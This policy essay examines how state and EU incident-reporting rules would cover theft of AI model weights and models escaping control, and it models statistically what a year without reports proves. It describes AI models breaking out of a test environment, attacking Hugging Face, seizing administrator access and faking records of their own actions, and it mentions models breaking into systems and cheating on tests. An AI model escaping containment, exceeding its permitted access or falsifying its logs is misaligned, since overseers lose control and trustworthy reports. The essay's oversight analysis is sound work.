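Reports could pile up quickly, given Mills's figure of tens of thousands of security incidents. If Cal OES received 20,000 reports in a year and spent half an hour on each, that would take 10,000 hours, or about five people working full time, before anyone investigated a case. A report of a stolen model could easily sit unread among thousands about models that had cheated on a test.

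Legislators could avoid most of this by requiring a report only when a person or a model got past a control and reached the weights or someone else's systems. Developers could cover minor incidents in periodic reports, which Arnold and Llerena favour for many events. The rule-making power they propose would also let an agency drop a category that produced little of value. Cal OES does not have that power now, so only the legislature could fix a badly drafted definition.

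The objection is strong against a rule that defines loss of control loosely, but much weaker against a rule on stolen weights, because successful thefts of frontier models are presumably rare.

### A collection of secrets

An agency that received detailed reports from every frontier developer would hold a record of how each company's security had failed. A foreign intelligence service could then learn about several companies' weaknesses by breaching that agency. Exempting the reports from public-records law would stop journalists from obtaining them, but it would not stop hackers like TeamPCP, which reportedly compromised the European Commission.

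A leaked incident report is most dangerous just after the incident, when the developer may not have fixed the flaw. If the flaw is in software that other companies use, the report could help attackers break into those companies too.

The first report therefore shouldn't contain technical details. A developer could say that somebody had copied its weights, when it found out, and whether the intruder still had access. It could explain how the intruder did it after fixing the flaw. Officials could also read the most sensitive logs at the company's offices instead of keeping copies.

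Arnold and Llerena want clear rules on confidentiality. They also want agencies to share reports with governors, legislators, federal officials and close allies, and to warn companies with the same weaknesses. Both aims are sensible, but they conflict because each additional recipient is another place from which someone could steal a report. An agency could reduce the risk by telling other companies what to fix without naming the developer, but anyone checking that developer's security claim needs to know its name.

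### Distraction during the response

In the first hours after a company discovers an intrusion, the engineers who can explain it are often the ones trying to stop it. If they have to help lawyers write a report, the intruder may have more time to copy files or hide the evidence. The company may also report things that turn out to be wrong, as Google might have done after its first inquiry into Linwei Ding.

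A two-stage report deals with most of this problem. If a full report would interfere with the response to an incident, Arnold and Llerena would accept a simple notice at first, then a thorough report once the company had resolved the incident or officials asked for one. The EU's Code of Practice already works similarly.

OpenAI voluntarily did much the same after the attack on Hugging Face, and nobody has suggested that its short first announcement hindered the response.

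Arnold and Llerena think many events, including ones like the Hugging Face attack, could have relaxed deadlines. That makes sense once a developer has shut down the models responsible, but less so for stolen weights, because the thief still has them and may be looking for a buyer. A notice of two or three sentences would take an engineer very little time and could give the police a chance to act before a sale.

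### Conflicting duties and higher costs

Frontier developers already face several reporting rules with different deadlines, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, from a Washington think tank, points out.

Suppose a listed developer that has signed the Code learns on Monday 11 January 2027 that criminals have copied its weights and that someone has been injured as a result. It decides the same day that the theft is material to investors.

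| Recipient | Report due |
|---|---|
| New York's new office, and two agencies in Illinois | 14 January |
| SEC | 15 January |
| EU AI Office | 16 January |
| Cal OES | 26 January |

If California alone dropped the harm condition, the company would also have to explain why a theft that injured nobody was reportable there but not in New York or Illinois.

Still, these duties differ but don't conflict, since no state forbids a report that another requires. A developer could prepare one account in time for the shortest deadline and adapt it for each recipient. The states could make this easier by agreeing on a common form. Dropping the harm condition would presumably also raise the standard a federal rule must meet to replace the report to Cal OES.

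Cost is a related objection. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI's proposals could create a "moat" protecting established companies, because smaller developers would have to spend heavily on staff and monitoring technology. OpenAI said that its stricter safeguards had taken "substantial engineering work" and delayed its research. A year earlier, it had warned Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs but that "early-stage teams often cannot".

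Kimura's point applies mainly to monitoring, since a short notice about a theft costs very little. The state could limit the expensive duties to large developers, as SB 53 already does with safety frameworks. Smaller frontier developers would then have weaker monitoring, even though their models might be just as useful to a thief. Kimura said the protections might be necessary despite the risk of a moat.

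### A reason not to look

Developers have to report only what they discover, so a wider duty could make them less willing to investigate. If Anthropic had expected its July search of old test logs to lead to a report, an investigation and perhaps a fine, its lawyers might have advised against the search. California's lawsuit against OpenAI makes such advice more plausible.

Arnold and Llerena point out that if a company has to report only what its risk assessments find, and no rule sets a minimum standard for them, it has a reason to skip the assessments or do them badly. They propose minimum requirements, and also suggest letting companies combine incidents into anonymous reports so that nobody gets punished for finding a problem. Officials could learn a good deal about common failures from anonymous reports, but could not use them to test a particular company's claims.

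OpenAI's proposed monitoring duty would help with attacks by models, because a developer could no longer avoid discovering them by not looking. Newsom also asked officials to consider placing independent assessors inside large developers to audit them periodically. These assessors could check that the monitoring worked and that someone acted on its results, which is where OpenAI fell short before the July attack.

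The equivalent duty for weights would be to record every access to them, keep the records long enough to investigate, and respond to unusual transfers. The EU's Code already calls for some alerts of this kind. OpenAI's proposal would not require any of these measures for catching human thieves, but California could include them in the baseline standards it is now considering. Without such a requirement, a developer with poor monitoring could fail to detect a theft and still comply with even the widest reporting duty.

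## What the rules would catch and how much silence proves

The table compares the competing definitions of a reportable incident by applying them to the same four cases. Three are real: the 2023 hack of OpenAI's staff forum, Linwei Ding's thefts from Google, and the attack on Hugging Face. In the fourth, which is hypothetical, criminals copy the complete weights of a developer's best model, the developer finds out, and nobody gets hurt.

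The table assumes that every rule was in force and applied to the company, although none existed when the first two incidents happened. California, New York and Illinois share a column because their laws have nearly identical definitions (MultiState, *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*). A question mark means the answer is doubtful.

| Incident | SB 1047 | SB 53, July 2025 draft | State laws as enacted | RAISE Act as first signed | EU Code |
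|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's forum, 2023 | No? Designs taken, not weights, but a control failed | No. No weights taken | No. No weights taken | No? As under SB 1047 | No? Designs might be "associated assets" of a model |
| Ding's thefts | No. Chip documents | No. No weights taken | No. No weights taken | No. Chip documents | No. Chip documents |
| Weights stolen, nobody hurt | Yes? If the theft demonstrably raises the risk of a critical harm | Yes. Every theft counts | No. Nobody hurt | Yes? If the theft is evidence of a raised risk | Yes? Unless the AI Act's narrower definition prevails |
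| Attack on Hugging Face | Yes? The model acted on its own, but the risk condition applies | Yes? Loss of control or deception | No? Only the deception class could apply | Yes? Good evidence of a raised risk | Yes? A cyberattack by the developer's model |

Only one of the twenty answers is an unqualified yes, and it comes from a draft that never became law.

### The forum, the chips and the stolen weights

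The hacker who broke into OpenAI's forum reportedly took neither weights nor a model, so the July draft of SB 53 and the enacted state laws clearly exclude the incident. The other three rules probably exclude it too, though less clearly. SB 1047 and the first version of New York's RAISE Act also covered the "critical failure" of technical or administrative controls, and a breached forum arguably qualified. But both also required the incident to affect the model and be linked to a greater risk of something like mass casualties, which would be hard to show for design notes from early 2023.

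Under the EU's Code of Practice, exfiltration includes the transfer of a model's "associated assets" from secure storage, and design notes might count as such assets. OpenAI could reply that a forum where its researchers discussed their work was not secure storage. That would defeat the argument that taking the notes was exfiltration, but it would reflect poorly on OpenAI's security.

Ding's documents described chips and data centres, and were less closely related to any particular model. A developer can therefore lose more than a thousand confidential documents without triggering any of these five rules.

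The rules differ most on the hypothetical theft of model weights. The July draft of SB 53, set out in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), would have required a report within 15 days of discovering the theft. The enacted laws don't require a report until someone is hurt.

Under SB 1047, whether a developer had to report the theft of a model would have depended on how dangerous the model was. A developer that guarded a model closely because it could help people make biological weapons would have found it hard to deny that the theft raised that risk, but if the model had no such abilities, the developer could plausibly have kept quiet.

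The first version of the RAISE Act, *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), had a similar condition. It also counted harm inflicted by "an intervening human actor", such as a thief, against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable, and better design, security or safety procedures could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

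A developer robbed by a foreign intelligence service could therefore have argued that the theft did not raise the risk of a "critical harm" as the Act defined it, because no reasonable security would have stopped the thieves. By reporting the theft, the developer would have come close to admitting that its security had been unreasonable. The argument is weaker when the thieves are criminals like those in the imaginary case, because a good developer claims to be able to stop them.

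The doubt about the EU Code arises because the AI Act's definition of a serious incident prevails over the Code's. *Recital 115*, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act, also adds to the doubt. It says that a developer should report when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident", and mentions model theft only later, among the things cybersecurity should prevent. This suggests that legislators saw theft mainly as something to prevent rather than report. But recitals only help to interpret the law, and this one doesn't rule out reporting a theft.

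The same recital makes it more likely that the Hugging Face attack was reportable in Europe. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers unreleased models, but the word "development" fits a model that causes harm during testing.

### Whether SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack

State senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the attack because of its "multiple state pathways". The definition of an incident in the State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) does contain four pathways, and two of them fit:

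- **A model acts on its own, other than at a user's request.** This fits. KQED notes that OpenAI had told its models to hack, but not to leave the test environment or break into another company.
- **Somebody steals or gains access to a model's weights.** This does not fit, since nobody has reported that the models reached any weights.
- **Technical or administrative controls critically fail.** This fits, because the models escaped from an environment that OpenAI had built to contain them.
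- **Somebody uses a model without authorization to cause or enable a critical harm.** This does not fit, because the attack caused far less damage than the bill required.

An incident counts under any of the four pathways only if it demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm, such as at least $500 million of damage from a model that commits a crime with little human oversight. The number of pathways therefore matters less than Wiener suggests.

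OpenAI could have argued that the attack did not increase that risk. The break-in at Hugging Face revealed that the models were already more dangerous, or less well contained, than people had thought, but it did not make a later disaster much more likely.

That argument is reasonable, but it would mean that almost nothing was reportable under the first pathway. When a model misbehaves on its own, the main reason to worry is usually what the behaviour reveals about the model. The bill's drafters presumably wanted developers to report such behaviour before it caused a disaster, so Wiener is probably right that the attack was reportable.

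The wording of the first RAISE Act fits better. It required "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk", and an attack can be evidence of a risk without adding to it. But the Act applied only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. If OpenAI had built and tested its unreleased model entirely outside New York, the state might have had to rely on the involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the attack.

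Wiener could have used a stronger example, his own July draft of SB 53. It covered any loss of control that damaged "rights in money or property", and Hugging Face had to investigate a break-in and replace credentials. It also covered a model that deceived its developer, even if the deception did not increase catastrophic risk, and the outside reviewers found that the models had faked some records of their own actions. OpenAI could have disputed both points, but either one would have been enough for the draft to cover the incident.

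SB 1047 would have added little to what California learned after the attack. The bill allowed 72 hours for a report, so if OpenAI discovered its role on 20 July, its report would have been due on 23 July, two days after it disclosed that role publicly on 21 July.

An earlier report could have been much more useful. On 5 July, OpenAI's staff found that someone had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service. If that was a critical failure of controls, a report would have been due by 8 July, three days before the attack on Hugging Face peaked. But the bill's condition would have been harder to meet at that point, because OpenAI could have said that it did not yet understand what had happened, and a compromised internal service is much weaker evidence of a coming catastrophe than an attack on another company.

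Wiener may have meant more than the reporting duty, which would make his claim easier to defend. SB 1047 would also have required annual independent audits from January 2026 and cybersecurity suited to the model's risks. If a violation had harmed someone's property, the state could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. Before any model escaped, an auditor might have asked how OpenAI contained its tests.

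### How much a silent year is worth

Suppose a developer claims its weights are safe from certain attackers and has reported no theft for a year. How much more confident should an official be in that claim?

The answer depends on four probabilities:

- *b*, the chance that such an attacker steals the weights during the year;
- *d*, the chance that the company detects the theft;
- *c*, the chance that the legal definition covers it;
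- *r*, the chance that the company then reports it.

A report needs all four, so the chance of a report is *b·d·c·r* and the chance of silence is 1 − *b·d·c·r*. Each probability is conditional on the steps before it, and for simplicity the calculation is limited to at most one theft per company per year.

Suppose a secure company has a 5% chance of losing its weights in a year and a weak one has a 50% chance. The official doesn't know which kind this company is, so they start with a 50% chance that it is secure. These numbers, and those below, are illustrative guesses. Nobody outside the companies knows the real ones, and the companies may not either.

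If *d* is 0.5, *c* is 0.1 and *r* is 0.8, a theft has only a 4% chance of producing a report (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8). The secure company then has a 99.8% chance of staying silent for the year, and the weak one has a 98% chance. By Bayes' rule, a year of silence raises the official's belief that the company is secure from 50% to 99.8 ÷ (99.8 + 98), or about 50.5%.

The table varies the inputs.

| Illustrative case | *d* | *c* | *r* | Belief in security after a silent year |
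|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow definition, moderate detection | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 50.5% |
| As above, but every theft is reportable | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 55.1% |
| Good detection, every theft reportable | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 61.7% |
| Perfect detection, definition and reporting | 1 | 1 | 1 | 65.5% |
| Secure company detects 90% of thefts, weak one 5% | 0.9 or 0.05 | 1 | 0.9 | 49.5% |

In the first case, the main obstacle is the definition of a reportable incident. If every theft were reportable, a year without reports would raise the official's belief to 55.1%. Improving the company's chance of detecting a theft from 0.5 to 0.9 would, on its own, raise it only to 50.8%, and having every company report everything it had to would raise it only to 50.6%.

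Even *c* = 0.1 is probably too high for the enacted state laws. It would mean that one detected theft in ten led to an injury that the developer could link to its stolen model. A thief who only wanted to study the model or sell access to it might never injure anyone.

The 65.5% in the fourth row is the highest figure possible after one silent year with these chances of theft. Half of all weak companies would get through the year without losing their weights, and even perfect reporting would not help the official tell them from secure ones.

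If the weak company's chance of theft were 10% and the secure one's 1%, perhaps because few criminals were trying, silence would be even weaker evidence of security. With good detection and a broad definition, the official would be only 51.9% confident that the company was secure.

Several silent years are better evidence than one. After five silent years, the official would reach about 92% in the third case but only 52% in the first. One silent year in the third case would be as informative as roughly 26 in the first. Both calculations assume that the company's security never changes, which is unrealistic over five years and even more so over 26.

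### When silence counts against a company

In the last row of the table, silence slightly lowers the official's confidence. The weak company suffers ten times as many thefts as the secure one but notices so few that it is less likely to report any.

In this example, silence stops being reassuring when the weak company's detection rate falls to 9%, a tenth of the secure company's. Below that, silence is evidence of weak security. A weak company that detected thefts just as well but hid more than nine tenths of those it detected would also look better than a secure company that reported 90% of its thefts. This is some cause for concern, because the study of share prices by Amir, Levi and Livne suggests that companies tend to withhold their worst attacks.

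A detection rate of 5% is extremely low for burglaries, but not for every kind of computer incident. Anthropic found three break-ins by its own models only when it searched its old test logs. An official who had taken the company's earlier silence as a sign of good containment would have been wrong.

Officials also have to allow for delays in detection. Suppose a developer eventually notices every theft, but always takes 122 days, the median lag for espionage in Mandiant's investigations. It would not discover thefts from the last third of the year until the following year. An official who judged the company on 31 December could therefore assume a detection rate of at most about 67%. An official who waited until the following summer could learn more from the same year without reports.

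The most useful extra information is therefore how well the company detects thefts. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires large developers to describe in their safety frameworks how they identify critical safety incidents, but it sets no standard for doing so. A practice theft would be better evidence than such a description. If testers tried to copy fake weights twenty times without warning the security team, and the team caught them eighteen times, an official would have some basis for estimating that the company detects about 90% of thefts, at least by thieves who use similar methods.

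The definition also affects detection. At the August hearing transcribed by CalMatters, Anthropic's Kyla Guru asked whether the law's computing threshold should be lower, because one of the models behind the company's break-ins was not a frontier model. A company that watched only the models covered by the law might reliably detect reportable thefts and still miss the theft of a smaller model that could do serious damage.

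### Silence seen from outside

Officials who receive the reports know whether one has arrived, but members of the public usually don't, because California keeps the reports confidential and will publish only anonymized totals. For them, the calculation must include a fifth probability, the chance that they hear about a report and learn which company sent it.

If they hear about one report in ten, a silent year raises their belief only from 50% to 50.9%, even with the good detection and reporting of the third case. If they never hear about reports, a silent year doesn't change their belief. Leaks and trials help a little, since a theft can become public without any report, as OpenAI's forum breach did.

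Even if no developer in the industry reported a theft for years, thefts could still be happening constantly. Suppose five developers each had their weights stolen once a year, and each theft had a 4% chance of being reported, as in the first case. The chance of no reports would be about 82% in any one year and about 29% over six years. The thefts would probably become visible in other ways, though, for instance if stolen models went on sale.

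### What a reported theft shows

A report is much stronger evidence than silence. In the first case, the secure company has a 0.2% chance of reporting a theft by an attacker its security claim covers, and the weak company has a 2% chance. If a report arrives, the odds are ten to one that the company is weak, and the official's confidence that it is secure falls from 50% to about 9%.

The fall is just as large in the third case, where reports are about twenty times as likely. If detection, coverage and reporting are the same for both companies, they affect how often reports arrive but not how much each one weakens a security claim. An occasional report is therefore no less damaging under a narrow definition that keeps most thefts from being reported.

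That result depends on knowing who the thief was. Anthropic's ASL-3 claim, for example, covers criminal groups but not the most capable states. Suppose that a state has a 30% chance of stealing the weights from either company, in addition to the chances of criminal theft above, and that each theft is equally likely to lead to a report.

| What the report establishes about the thief | Belief that the company is secure against criminals |
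|---|---|
| A criminal group | 9% |
| Unknown | 30% |
| A state | 50% |

A theft by a state does not help the official decide whether the company could stop criminals, so a company that has lost its weights has a strong incentive to blame a state. The official should not simply accept its word. If secure companies always identified the thief correctly and weak ones always blamed a state, a report that blamed a state would lower the official's belief that the company is secure to about 27%.

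A reported theft can suggest either that a company is secure or that it is weak, depending on who discovered the theft. Suppose again that the secure company detects 90% of thefts and the weak one only 5%. If the official knows only that a company found and reported a criminal theft, the probability that it is the secure company is about 64%, because the weak one would probably have missed the theft. If the police discovered the theft, and would have done so equally easily at either company, the probability falls back to 9%.

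The third thing to establish is which asset the intruder reached. An intruder who reached a server next to the weights has beaten some of the controls that protect them, but may or may not have been able to beat the rest. For example, OpenAI models gained administrator control over part of the company's cloud systems in July 2026, and the published accounts do not establish whether they could have reached the weights. If the logs show that an intruder tried to open the weight files and failed, the incident is some evidence that the last control works, but if the intruder never tried, it is no evidence about that control.

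How much a single theft can prove depends on how the company worded its claim. A theft makes "highly protected" less believable but doesn't disprove it, whereas a promise that two people approve every access is false if even one access went ahead without both approvals.

The EU Code's Security Goal is somewhere in between. Its benchmark is an attack by ten professionals working for several months with up to €1 million. If investigators found that two people had taken the weights in a weekend with a stolen password, that would be very strong evidence that the developer had missed the goal. But if forty people had worked on the theft for two years, the developer might have met the goal and still lost the weights.

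Few of the American rules would have given officials these facts automatically. The July draft of SB 53 and the first RAISE Act required little more than a date and a short description, much like California's current form.

SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act would have made it easier for officials to find the claim they needed to test. Under SB 1047, California's Attorney General could have asked for a developer's unredacted safety protocol, which had to be specific enough for an outsider to "readily ascertain" whether the company had followed it. Under the first RAISE Act, New York officials could have seen a developer's protocol with only the redactions that federal law required. With that protocol and the developer's logs, an investigator could have worked out which claim, if any, the theft had disproved.
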